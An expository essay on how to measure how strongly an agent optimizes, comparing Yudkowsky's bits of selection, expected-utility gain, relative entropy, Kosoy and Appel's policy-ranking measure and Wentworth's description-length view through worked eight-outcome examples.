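# Measuring how much an agent optimizes: bits of selection, expected utility and information cost

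## What must be fixed before optimization can be measured?

Agent foundations is a field of mathematical research into what agents are and how they pursue goals. One of its unsolved problems is how to measure optimization, meaning how strongly an agent, such as a person, a company or a chess program, has pushed the world towards the outcomes it ranks highly. Researchers have proposed two main kinds of measure. One is counted in bits, and the score is higher the less likely a result this good would have been if nobody had aimed for it. The other uses expected utility, and the score is the average improvement over what would have happened by default.

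Work on measuring optimization takes information theory as its model. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that reviews several proposals, starts by observing that information was a vague notion until the mathematician Claude Shannon devised standard measures of it, which work on one scale whatever a message is about. The essay looks for a similar scale for optimization.

Measures in bits and measures in utility can disagree badly. Suppose one agent picks the heaviest of a million grains of rice that all weigh nearly the same. A random pick would do as well one time in a million, but the grain is worth hardly more than an average one. A second agent finds a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and that is equally likely to be in either position, and sets it to "saved". A random setting would be right half the time. The first agent scores about 20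 bits, since a million is roughly 2 to the 20th power, and the second scores 1 bit, yet the second achieves far more utility. The switch example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the essay that proposed counting in bits.

We can't say which of two agents optimized more until we have specified what the possible outcomes are, how likely each was to begin with, which are better than others, and, for measures based on expected utility, how much better.

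### Outcomes and two distributions over them

Measuring optimization first requires a set of outcomes that covers every way things could turn out, with no overlaps. It also requires two probability distributions over that set. The default distribution, p, gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does not act, or acts without aiming at the goal. The achieved distribution, q, gives the probability of each outcome once the agent has acted. Both are distributions rather than single outcomes because actions rarely guarantee results. For example, a gambler can win a bad bet, so a good outcome doesn't show that q was good.

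The running example has eight outcomes, with utilities 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. The default distribution p gives each outcome probability 1/8, so the default mean utility is 3.5. Suppose an agent has just enough control to rule out the four worst outcomes. Its distribution q gives each of the other four probability 1/4, which raises the mean utility to 5.5.

### Ranking outcomes and scoring them

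A preference ordering ranks outcomes without cycles, so that for any two outcomes, at least one is as good as the other. An ordering is enough to place outcome 6 above outcome 5, but not to choose between gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. The chance of rain is 0.6, and a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. The walker most prefers staying dry without an umbrella, then staying dry with one, then getting wet. This ranking can favor either choice, depending on the scores given to the outcomes. If the scores are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher average, 5 against 4 for leaving it. If they are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it has the higher average, 4.4 against 4.

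Averaging over uncertain outcomes requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, where the size of the gaps between numbers matters as well as their order. The expected utility of a distribution is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derived the gaps from preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a lottery whose outcome is either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If they find the two equally attractive when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

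The person's preferences don't determine those two end points, though. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. These numbers are four times the old ones plus one, and they describe the same preferences equally well. In general, if a function u represents somebody's preferences over gambles, then so does a × u + b, for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Mathematicians call such a change a positive affine transformation. The zero and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary in the same way, and Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both.

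This is why "the agent gained five units of utility" means nothing on its own. In the eight-outcome example, the agent raised the mean from 3.5 to 5.5, a gain of 2. If we multiply every utility by 100, the gain becomes 200, even though the agent, its preferences and its action haven't changed. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect the gain, because the constant cancels when we subtract one mean from the other. A ratio of differences stays the same under every permitted change. In this example, the gain is two sevenths of the distance from the worst outcome to the best on either scale.

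The same looseness prevents comparisons between agents. Two people might agree on the ranking of the three cities and on the three-quarters lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Cardiff could still be a dream come true for one of them and merely the least bad option for the other. Their preferences don't determine how to convert one person's utility into the other's. To compare the rice-sorter with the world-saver in utility, somebody has to judge both by a single utility function, which need not belong to either of them.

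Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists whenever preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others does not reverse the preference between them.

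People do break the last of these. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many take a certain $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function yields both choices. A utility-based measure can't be applied to such a person, but they can still rank outcomes, which is one reason to want a measure that needs only the ranking.

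### Information, in bits and nats

The other half of the toolkit comes from Shannon (1948), *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and later work. The information content of an event is the logarithm of one over its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, the same as correctly predicting three fair coin tosses. Because of the logarithm, the information contents of independent events add. For example, two independent events with probabilities 1/8 and 1/4 have a joint probability of 1/32, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 bits. Selection bits, the first of the two ways to measure optimization, are the information content of the event "an outcome at least as good as the one obtained".

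With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One nat is 1.443 bits, so 3 bits are about 2.08 nats. Bits are convenient for counting, and nats for calculus. Switching between them rescales every figure by the same factor, so the choice doesn't affect comparisons. The choice of a utility unit is not harmless in this way, because nobody can convert one person's utility into another's.

Entropy is the average information content of a distribution:

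H(p) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x))

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. In the example, the default distribution p has an entropy of 3 bits, the maximum for eight outcomes, and the agent that rules out the lower half reduces this to 2 bits. But the entropy of the resulting distribution q doesn't depend on p. If p was already narrow, q could have low entropy even though the agent changed little, so a measure of change has to compare q with p directly.

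Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, makes that comparison:

D(q||p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

In the example, every outcome still in play has gone from 1/8 to 1/4. Each ratio is 2, so D(q||p) is exactly 1 bit. Study notes under the title *2.3 Relative Entropy and Mutual Information* describe the quantity as the inefficiency of assuming one distribution when another is the true one. The same notes warn that it is not a real distance, because it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The asymmetry can be drastic. D(q||p) is 1 bit here, but D(p||q) is infinite, since q gives zero probability to four outcomes that p treats as live possibilities. (Readers who go back to Shannon should know that "relative entropy" means something else there: the ratio of a source's entropy to the highest it could have.)

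Relative entropy, D(q||p), measures how far an agent has moved the distribution, but not whether the change raised expected utility. An agent that ruled out the upper half of the list, lowering the mean to 1.5, would also have moved the distribution by 1 bit. The free-energy account of bounded agents fixes this by treating the divergence as a penalty to be weighed against expected utility.

The last quantity is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an observation X and an action Y it is

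I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log(p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)))

The mutual information between two variables is the relative entropy between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. Suppose a light shows red or green with equal probability, and an agent should press the left button on red and the right button on green. If it always presses correctly, the mutual information between light and button is 1 bit. If it always presses left, the mutual information is 0. If it is right three times in four, whichever colour shows, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. Mutual information is used when an agent can look before it acts, and in that setting it is called the rate.

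### Choosing the default

Every measure of optimization built from these parts depends on the default distribution p. Suppose an agent brings about outcome 7 with certainty. Against the even default, this is 3 bits of optimization and a gain of 3.5 in expected utility. If the default instead gave outcome 7 probability 1/2 and split the rest equally among the other seven outcomes, the default mean would be 5, and the same action would count as 1 bit and a gain of 2. If the default gave outcome 7 zero probability, the bit count would be infinite, so p must give some probability to every outcome the agent might bring about.

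*Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows p to represent beliefs about the outcome either if the agent does not act or if it takes some default action. The first reading is natural when it is easy to imagine the agent absent or idle, but less so for an airline pilot. If "no action" means letting go of the controls on the approach, every routine landing counts as a large amount of optimization, and the score reflects the aircraft more than the pilot.

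The default could also be a random action, but then it depends on which actions are available. If the agent has eight buttons, one for each outcome, a random press gives the even default. If it has ten, and three of them lead to outcome 7, a random press gives that outcome probability 3/10, and reaching it counts as 1.7 bits instead of 3. Yudkowsky's simplest version avoids buttons by counting outcomes directly, as if the result were drawn at random from the whole list. This still requires deciding beforehand which differences make two outcomes distinct, because splitting outcome 7 into two variants that the agent values equally raises the probability of drawing a top outcome from 1/8 to 2/9.

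The baseline can also be the agent's habitual policy, meaning the way it usually behaves. A chess master who plays a strong but routine move then scores close to zero, because the master would have played it anyway. This baseline is reasonable for measuring what an hour of thought added to the player's first instinct, but it seems a poor measure of how good the player is, because it leaves out the skill already present in the player's habits.

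Finally, p can be an observer's beliefs. Yudkowsky reads the default this way when he describes the measure as how much a result would surprise someone who assumed no optimization process was present. The number then depends on the observer. In his example, a human assigns a high default probability to a solution that seems obvious, so it earns little credit, even though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. He suggests that people in 2008 were so unimpressed by AI partly because they were unknowingly measuring from a human baseline rather than from random noise.

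In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader distrusted this dependence because it seems to imply that learning more about an agent's inner workings makes its results less optimized. Another commenter answered that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimizer. The observer asks how surprising the result would be in that case, and can do so while knowing that an optimizer exists. The first reader objected that, to somebody who knows everything, nothing would then ever be an optimizer. The second answer was that Yudkowsky's figure measures how much optimization is happening and does not define optimization, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. The observer must still know where the optimizer ends and its surroundings begin, because working out what the world would be like without the optimizer requires removing it and keeping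 everything else.

Another commenter on the same essay made the point with tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A sensible measure should reflect that difference, and a default distribution p can do so by making tacos improbable in deserts. But then the choice of p largely determines how hard the task is judged to be, before any formula is applied. The commenter called finding the right default "the entire problem, basically". That slightly overstates it, because people who agree on p must still decide whether to count bits or utility, and the rice-sorter and the world-saver show how much that decision can change the result. But if they disagree on p, no choice of formula will make their numbers agree.

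## How do bits of selection measure optimization?

Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking of outcomes and a way to say how much of the space of outcomes each one takes up. To apply it, we start from the outcome the agent obtained, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and add up their share of the space. The score in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky finds the share by counting when the list of outcomes is finite, and by integrating over some measure when it isn't. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the default distribution p in both cases, which gives

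selection bits of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x), with P computed from p.

A score of 2 bits then means that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing this well. In the eight-outcome example, the scores are:

| Outcome | Default probability of doing at least as well | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
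| 5 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 2/8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 3 |

The second-best outcome scores 2 bits because two of the eight outcomes are at least as good. Moving from outcome 6 to outcome 7 adds one bit, while moving from outcome 0 to outcome 1 adds about a fifth of a bit, although each step raises utility by one unit.

Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because real optimizers hit targets too small to express conveniently as ordinary fractions. Shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Scores from independent problems also add up, as information contents do. The quantity is therefore a running total, although Yudkowsky calls it "optimization power". The chess computer Deep Blue's total grows with every game it wins, even though its programmers wrote it only once.

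Yudkowsky also relates the score to entropy. Setting the world-saving switch to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty from something the agent cares about. The second law of thermodynamics requires that bit of entropy to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat, which the agent doesn't care about. He argues that if agents cared as much about waste heat as about switches, the second law would make optimization impossible.

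### What the bits are evidence of

The score measures how surprising a result would be if no optimizer were present, so Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers. But any event ranks first in some ordering of outcomes. A particular jumbled sequence of thirty coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, and if it came up, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits.

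His answer borrows from the minimum message length principle, under which the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total description, including the hypothesis itself. Describing a mind that wants those thirty flips takes at least as many bits as listing the flips, so assuming such a mind doesn't shorten the description. A goal is worth assuming only if stating it takes fewer bits than stating the facts it predicts. We don't need to assume a goal for a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands heads" is already short. Assuming a goal helps most when we can predict a narrow result but not the steps that lead to it, as when we expect a strong chess player to win without knowing which moves they will make.

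A commenter on the essay objected that the score repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability, if there is no real effect, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. Selection bits are minus the logarithm of such a probability. Bayesian updating instead requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual outcome if there is an optimizer, divided by its probability if there isn't. Suppose we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the default does this well only one time in 1,024.

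The commenter thought the measure might work out if an optimizer were equally likely to reach any number of bits, but the score would still overstate the evidence. If outcomes are continuous and an optimizer is equally likely to reach any level between 0 and 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome favors an optimizer by about 15 to 1, and anything under about 6 bits is evidence against one. Each extra bit doubles the ratio, so at 20 bits it is about 15,000 to 1. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore looks right for very high scores, as long as optimizers that good are not extremely rare, but it can be wrong for low scores. The objection applies to using the score to detect optimizers, and leaves open whether the score is a good measure of how much an optimizer has done.

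The score depends on how likely the outcome would be without the optimizer, so knowing the optimizer well doesn't reduce it. For example, the builder of a room-tidying robot may be certain that it works. If the builder gives the room only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, the robot still scores 11 bits, and learning more about how messy the room would have stayed can raise the score. A builder who distrusts this hypothetical reasoning can run an experiment, making the same mess several times and keeping the robot out.

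The default is harder to find in other cases. A passenger whose friend is driving to the airport expects to arrive on time whichever way the friend turns at the next junction, because the friend would correct a wrong turn. To find the default, the passenger has to forget that the friend is heading for the airport while remembering everything about the roads, and it is not obvious how to do that in general.

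### The score when nobody is optimizing

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging the selection bits over the achieved distribution q. The agent that rules out the four worst outcomes scores 1.85 bits, the average of 1, 1.42, 2 and 3.

An agent that changes nothing doesn't score zero on this average. If q is the same as p, the average of all eight scores in the table is 1.09 bits. For a continuous utility, the figure is the same whatever the utility function and the default. Let t be the default probability of doing at least as well as the outcome obtained. Under the default, t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since a tenth of all draws land in the top tenth, half land in the top half, and so on. The average score in nats is then

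∫₀¹ −ln t dt = 1,

or 1.44 bits. Discrete outcomes bring the figure down, because each outcome's own probability counts towards "at least as good". With two equally likely outcomes, the average is half a bit.

Small scores are therefore hard to interpret. An agent that rules out the four best outcomes does harm but still averages 0.32 bits. Adding up scores makes this worse. Over a hundred independent rounds of the eight-outcome example, an idle process would total about 109 bits.

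One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested subtracting the average score that q would get if q were also the default, a correction modelled on relative entropy. The agent that removes the worst outcomes then scores 1.85 − 0.85 = 1 bit, the agent that removes the best ones scores 0.32 − 0.85 = −0.53 bits, and an agent that changes nothing scores zero. For continuous outcomes, the amount subtracted is always 1 nat. The corrected score distinguishes the helpful agent from the harmful one, whereas relative entropy is 1 bit for both.

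Neither version can compare risky actions reliably. A coin toss between outcomes 0 and 7 has an expected utility of 3.5, so it is worse than getting outcome 5 for certain, which has a utility of 5. If the utility of outcome 7 is raised from 7 to 100, the coin toss has an expected utility of 50 and is much better. The ranking of the eight outcomes is the same in both cases, so no score that uses only the ranking can order the two actions correctly both times. The plain average gives the coin toss the higher score, 1.5 bits to 1.42, and the corrected one gives the certain outcome the higher score, 1.42 bits to 1.

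### Ranking policies instead of outcomes

Yudkowsky's essay suggests a fix, which is to score the plan instead of the outcome. Someone who knows the agent's utility function and the probability of each consequence of a plan can measure how improbably high the plan's expected utility is among all possible plans.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel gave this a formula in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), which sets out a theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical world. They rank policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and observations. With EU for expected utility, the measure is

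g = −log Pr[EU(π) ≥ EU(π*)],

where π* is the policy that the agent's program actually carries out, and π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline mixture of policies. If one random policy in a thousand does at least as well as the agent's, the agent scores about 10 bits.

Kosoy and Appel write the formula in terms of losses, so their inequality is reversed. They also evaluate each policy by its worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions, whereas the version above uses a single distribution. They call g "physicalist intelligence". Kosoy had earlier used the name "goal-directed intelligence" for a closely related measure that also penalizes the complexity of the goal and of the agent's beliefs.

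Suppose the baseline consists of nine equally likely policies. Eight of them each guarantee a different one of the eight outcomes, and the ninth tosses the coin between outcomes 0 and 7. With the original utilities, guaranteeing outcome 5 scores 1.58 bits, because three of the nine policies do at least as well, and the coin toss scores 0.85 bits, because five do. If outcome 7 is worth 100, the coin toss scores 2.17 bits and guaranteeing outcome 5 scores 1.17. In both cases, the policy with the higher expected utility now gets the higher score.

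Beyond that, utility has no effect on the size of the score. Raising the utility of outcome 7 from 100 to a million leaves all nine scores unchanged, and the policy that guarantees it gets 3.17 bits however far its utility exceeds the runner-up's. Multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant also changes nothing, because the same policies still do at least as well. Luck doesn't affect the score either, since a gambler who wins a bad bet was still following a bad policy. However, the zero point is still a problem, because a policy drawn at random from the baseline scores up to 1 nat on average.

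The measure takes the agent's utility function as given, so it faces the same difficulty as the thirty coin flips. Even a table gets a very high score if its utility function is to be exactly the table it is. *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's plan for an AI that works out who its user is and what that user wants, corrects for this by subtracting the complexity of the utility function, meaning the length of the shortest program that computes it. A program for the goal "be exactly this table" has to include a complete description of the table, so the subtraction cancels the table's high score.

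Whoever does the measuring again chooses the baseline mixture. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to policies that short programs can produce, roughly halving the weight for each extra bit of program. If a 500-bit program can produce the agent's policy, that policy alone makes up about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the baseline, so the agent can't score much more than 500 bits however well it does. Programs that search through every option and take the best can be very short, so their maximum scores can be low. A comment on Kosoy's *The learning-theoretic agenda* (2023) raises a similar worry about a later measure of agency, that some very agentic programs might score low because explicit optimization algorithms are simple.

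### Rare solutions that are hardly better

Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that counting bits measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He gave the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and wrote that such an AI "is not one to fear".

One commenter replied that this is a feature of the measure. If a far rarer solution is hardly any better, then the world doesn't allow much improvement in that direction, and we shouldn't blame the optimizer. Another pointed out that the problem itself fixes how value depends on rarity. Suppose every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. A third commenter questioned the phrase "a tiny bit better". An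 investor who maximizes dollars and one who maximizes the logarithm of dollars rank definite results identically, so their bit counts agree, but they disagree about which improvements are tiny. (They also rank gambles differently, as someone added.)

These replies defend bits well as a measure of difficulty. Accepting them also means accepting most of what Armstrong said, because we can't tell what a given number of bits is worth without knowing how value rises with rarity on that problem, and the score doesn't include this. Policy-level scores don't either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats the omission as a defect and asks for a measure that gives the second-best of three outcomes more credit when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

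### Easy environments and hard searches

Another objection is that a high score may reflect an easy environment more than a capable agent. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but if we count over all possible worlds, pressing the first scores far higher.

Making a random press the default handles this case. The better button then scores 1 bit and the other scores 0. The policy-level measure gives the same answer when half the policies in the baseline press each button, because it compares the agent only with other policies in the same position. The agent then gets no credit for having such a button within reach, which seems right for measuring how well it chose but wrong for measuring how much it can change the world.

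A random default can still give odd results. An agent that wants to print the smallest possible number will print 0. This scores 33 bits on a printer limited to ten digits and 66 bits on one limited to twenty, though the task is no harder. A simplicity prior over policies helps here, because a very short program prints 0 on either printer.

A related problem remains whichever random default we choose. Bits of selection don't measure how hard a solution is to compute. One of Armstrong's commenters illustrated this with two tasks. In the first, a program must find the number that, added to one given number, produces another. In the second, it must find values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. If we set up the tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed on both, solving either one counts for the same number of bits. But the first task takes only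 subtraction, while no known method solves the second quickly in every case. The commenter concluded that a measure is not very useful if it rates a desk calculator equal to a program that could quickly solve any such formula.

Yudkowsky had answered a similar point in 2008. He said he was measuring the size of the target, and that how hard the target is to find depends on who is searching. A later comment on his essay separates power, which we can observe from effects on the world regardless of how the search works, from effort, which depends heavily on the method of search. Selection bits measure power. To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky proposed dividing the bits by the resources used.

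Resources affect the score indirectly. One critic in Armstrong's thread complained that exhaustive search would always get the maximum score, because the definition doesn't mention time or memory. The reply was that the measure scores the outcome achieved. An AI that faces destruction in a year, and spends the year on an exhaustive search that doesn't finish, achieves nothing and scores zero. The score therefore applies to a particular system, with its code, hardware and available time, rather than to an algorithm alone. Money and influence also raise the score, since both let people reach unlikely goals. When a commenter raised this, Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate raw bits in an arbitrary domain with intelligence.

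### Does optimization need utilities at all?

Most of the repairs so far add utilities to the measure. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Alex Altair, a researcher who was drafting a series of essays on optimization, argued that utilities don't belong there. In his view, optimization is just a system's state moving up an ordering. He said agents need utility functions because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results.

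Altair's example has five states, ranked from A (worst) to E (best). An agent in state C can take a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. With evenly spaced utilities the two gambles tie, and a slight change in the spacing can break the tie. Gradient descent doesn't involve such choices, because it only adjusts numbers repeatedly in whichever direction lowers some quantity. Natural selection doesn't involve them either, since mutations happen at random and some of the mutants die. Altair said he had never needed to put weights on the ordering when trying to understand optimization.

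Another participant suggested that weights might also make sense for systems without agents. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as something like a utility function. The participant admitted that it is somewhat circular to infer a utility function from a system's behavior and then use it to measure how well the system optimizes.

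Altair was working only with deterministic systems, which follow a single path to a single result. His position holds up well there, because Yudkowsky's original score for one definite outcome needs no utilities. But when the result is uncertain, averaging the scores gives the states numerical values as well as an order. If Altair's five states are equally likely by default, the second gamble averages 1.39 bits and the first 1.02. The average breaks the tie only because it spaces the states by the logarithm of their rarity, and the ordering from A to E doesn't justify that spacing.

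## Why is expected utility gain not already a measure of optimization?

The expected utility gain is not already a measure of optimization because its size depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. The gain is EU(q) − EU(p), where EU(q) is the expected utility under the achieved distribution and EU(p) is the expected utility under the default. It uses the agent's own utility function to set the distances between outcomes, which we need in order to average over uncertain results. It is zero for an agent that changes nothing, positive for one that helps and negative for one that does harm, and it ranks gambles exactly as the agent's preferences do. To turn the gain into a measure, we have to divide it by something that grows by the same factor when we change the unit.

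### Dividing by the current level

Altair later argued for leaving utilities out of measures of optimization, but he included them in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). There he compared two optimizers that reach equally good outcomes and have the same default chance of doing at least as well, so selection bits score them equally. If one passed up vastly better outcomes while the other missed only slight improvements, the second seems more impressive, but the bits don't reflect this.

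He therefore looked for a formula based on how fast expected utility changes over time. He wanted the score to have the same sign as that change. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he thought optimizers naturally improve themselves and so get better and better returns. Dividing the rate of change by expected utility gives exponential growth. But if expected utility is negative and falling, the two minus signs cancel and the decline counts as optimization. Altair ended up with

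optimization = (rate of change of EU) / |EU|,

although he thought the absolute value looked ad hoc. One commenter doubted the requirement of exponential growth, arguing that utility can only grow exponentially if optimization is itself increasing.

*Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives the version for two distributions as (EU(q) − EU(p)) / |EU(p)|. In the eight-outcome example, the agent that rules out the four worst outcomes scores 2/3.5, or 0.57. Multiplying every utility by 100 changes neither the agent's preferences nor its score. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the preferences unchanged, but it changes the score. Adding 10 lowers the score to 0.15, subtracting 3 instead raises it to 4, and subtracting 3.5 leaves it undefined because the denominator is zero.

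Altair saw the problem and suggested that utility might have a natural zero. He argued that nobody would say stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car 1,002,000. He proposed that zero utility means having no resources, since an optimizer without resources can't do anything. A commenter answered that the utility of a stubbed toe means the change compared with not stubbing it, which doesn't fix a zero for the whole scale. The commenter also thought Altair was confusing how good the present state is with the means of reaching better states later. Both objections seem right. The commenter saw some merit in setting the zero at whatever would happen if the agent didn't exist, but with two distributions that makes EU(p) zero, so the formula divides by zero.

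Another commenter proposed dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of all the agent's options. This removes both the arbitrary zero and the arbitrary unit. If the agent has eight buttons, one for each outcome, the standard deviation is 2.29, and pressing the button for outcome 7 scores 3.5/2.29 = 1.53 on any scale.

### Measuring from the worst outcome

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to add utilities to selection bits by measuring every utility from that of the worst outcome, w:

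score of x = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all y ]

The fraction is the share of the default's expected utility, measured relative to the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as x. Rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change it. In the eight-outcome example, outcome 7 provides 7 of the 28 units, so it scores 2 bits. Outcomes 6 and 7 together provide 13, so outcome 6 scores 1.11 bits.

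The problem is that an outcome that never happens can change the scores. Suppose we add a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability under both distributions. All the real outcomes are now at least 1,000 units above the worst one, so the differences between their utilities hardly affect the scores. The scores rise back to almost exactly the plain selection bits, 3 for outcome 7 and 2 for outcome 6, although the essay warns that an addition like this can make the score arbitrarily low.

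The formula also fails in the case it was meant for. The essay's goal was to give the second-best of three outcomes a higher score when it is nearly as good as the best. The formula always gives it zero, because the worst outcome adds nothing to the sum and the other two make up all of it. The scores for the best outcome are odd too. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, getting the best one scores 0.93 bits. If they are worth 0, 1 and 10, it scores only 0.14 bits, even though it is now the only outcome worth much. The score is low because the best outcome already makes up most of the default's expected utility.

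A simpler fix is to pick two reference outcomes, x₁ and x₂, and divide the gain by u(x₁) − u(x₂). With outcomes 7 and 0 as references, the agent that rules out the lower half scores 2/7 however we rescale its utility. But if we use the same pair for every agent, the denominator is negative for any agent that prefers x₂ to x₁, so its improvements get negative scores. We can avoid this by always using the agent's own best and worst outcomes, but then irrelevant disasters affect the score again. If the impossible outcome has utility −1,000, the score falls from 2/7 to 2/1,007.

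### Turning utility into code length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, converted utility into bits directly. Efficient codes give short descriptions to common things. Morse code, for example, uses one symbol for the letter e and four for q. If outcomes follow a distribution m, the code that is shortest on average uses −log₂ m(x) bits for outcome x. Wentworth describes optimization as pushing the world into states that are short to describe in some chosen code. If the code is designed for a world that probably contains a house, a builder who turns a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

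To convert a utility function into a code, we choose m so that its logarithm rises in proportion to utility:

log₂ m(x) = α u(x) − log₂ Z, where Z = Σ 2^(α u(x))

Here α can be any positive number, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The average description length under the achieved distribution is then

log₂ Z − α EU(q).

The agent can't affect log₂ Z, so minimizing the average code length maximizes expected utility. The conversion also works in reverse, since the negative of the code length is a utility function. If utility has no upper limit, as with an agent that always wants more paperclips, Z can be infinite. Wentworth therefore compares code lengths with one another, because their differences stay finite.

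In the eight-outcome example with α = 1, outcome 7 takes 0.99 bits to describe, and each step down the list adds one bit. The default averages 4.49 bits and the agent that rules out the lower half averages 2.49. The agent saves 2 bits because its expected utility gain is 2 units. If we double all the utilities, it saves 4 bits by doing the same thing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that these bits are units of utility under another name. Choosing α carefully doesn't fix the problem, because every positive α describes the same preferences and the saving is always α times the gain.

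The two kinds of bits are easy to confuse, as an exchange below Wentworth's essay shows. A commenter imagined someone who hates a quarter of 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and likes the rest equally. Getting into the liked states narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however strong the person's feelings are. Wentworth called this a feature, because changes in utility have no absolute size while compression does. This holds for the narrowing, which is the number of selection bits, but the saving in his code lengths depends on the scale factor α. With utilities of 1 and 0 and all states equally likely by default, the agent saves α/4 bits, which is a quarter of a bit if α is 1 and 25 bits if α is 100.

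The conversion is still useful for other purposes. The average description length splits into two parts:

H(q) + D(q||m),

the entropy of the achieved distribution plus its divergence from m. If the agent can't change the entropy, maximizing expected utility is the same as making the world resemble m as closely as possible, so the utility function amounts to a model of the world the agent is aiming for. Wentworth shows that we can always set up the problem so that the entropy is fixed. If an agent chooses whether a coin or a die will settle some matter, for instance, we can suppose that both get thrown anyway and include both results in the description. Without such a device, copying m isn't the agent's best option. In the example, matching m exactly costs 1.96 bits on average, while getting outcome 7 for certain costs 0.99.

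Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already found the same connection, and a commenter confirmed it. Friston's theory of active inference represents preferences as a probability distribution, which he often builds from a utility function in this way.

### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

Instead of testing formulas one at a time, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what a good measure should satisfy. They write the measure as OP(p, q, u), a number that depends on the default, the achieved distribution and the utility function. They assume a finite set of outcomes and set six formal conditions:

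- Continuity: small changes in p, q or u produce only small changes in the score.
- Invariance under positive scaling: OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
- Invariance under translation: OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every number β.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever EU(q) = EU(p).
- Strict monotonicity: OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever EU(q) > EU(r).
- Convex-linearity: OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λ OP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ) OP(p, r, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

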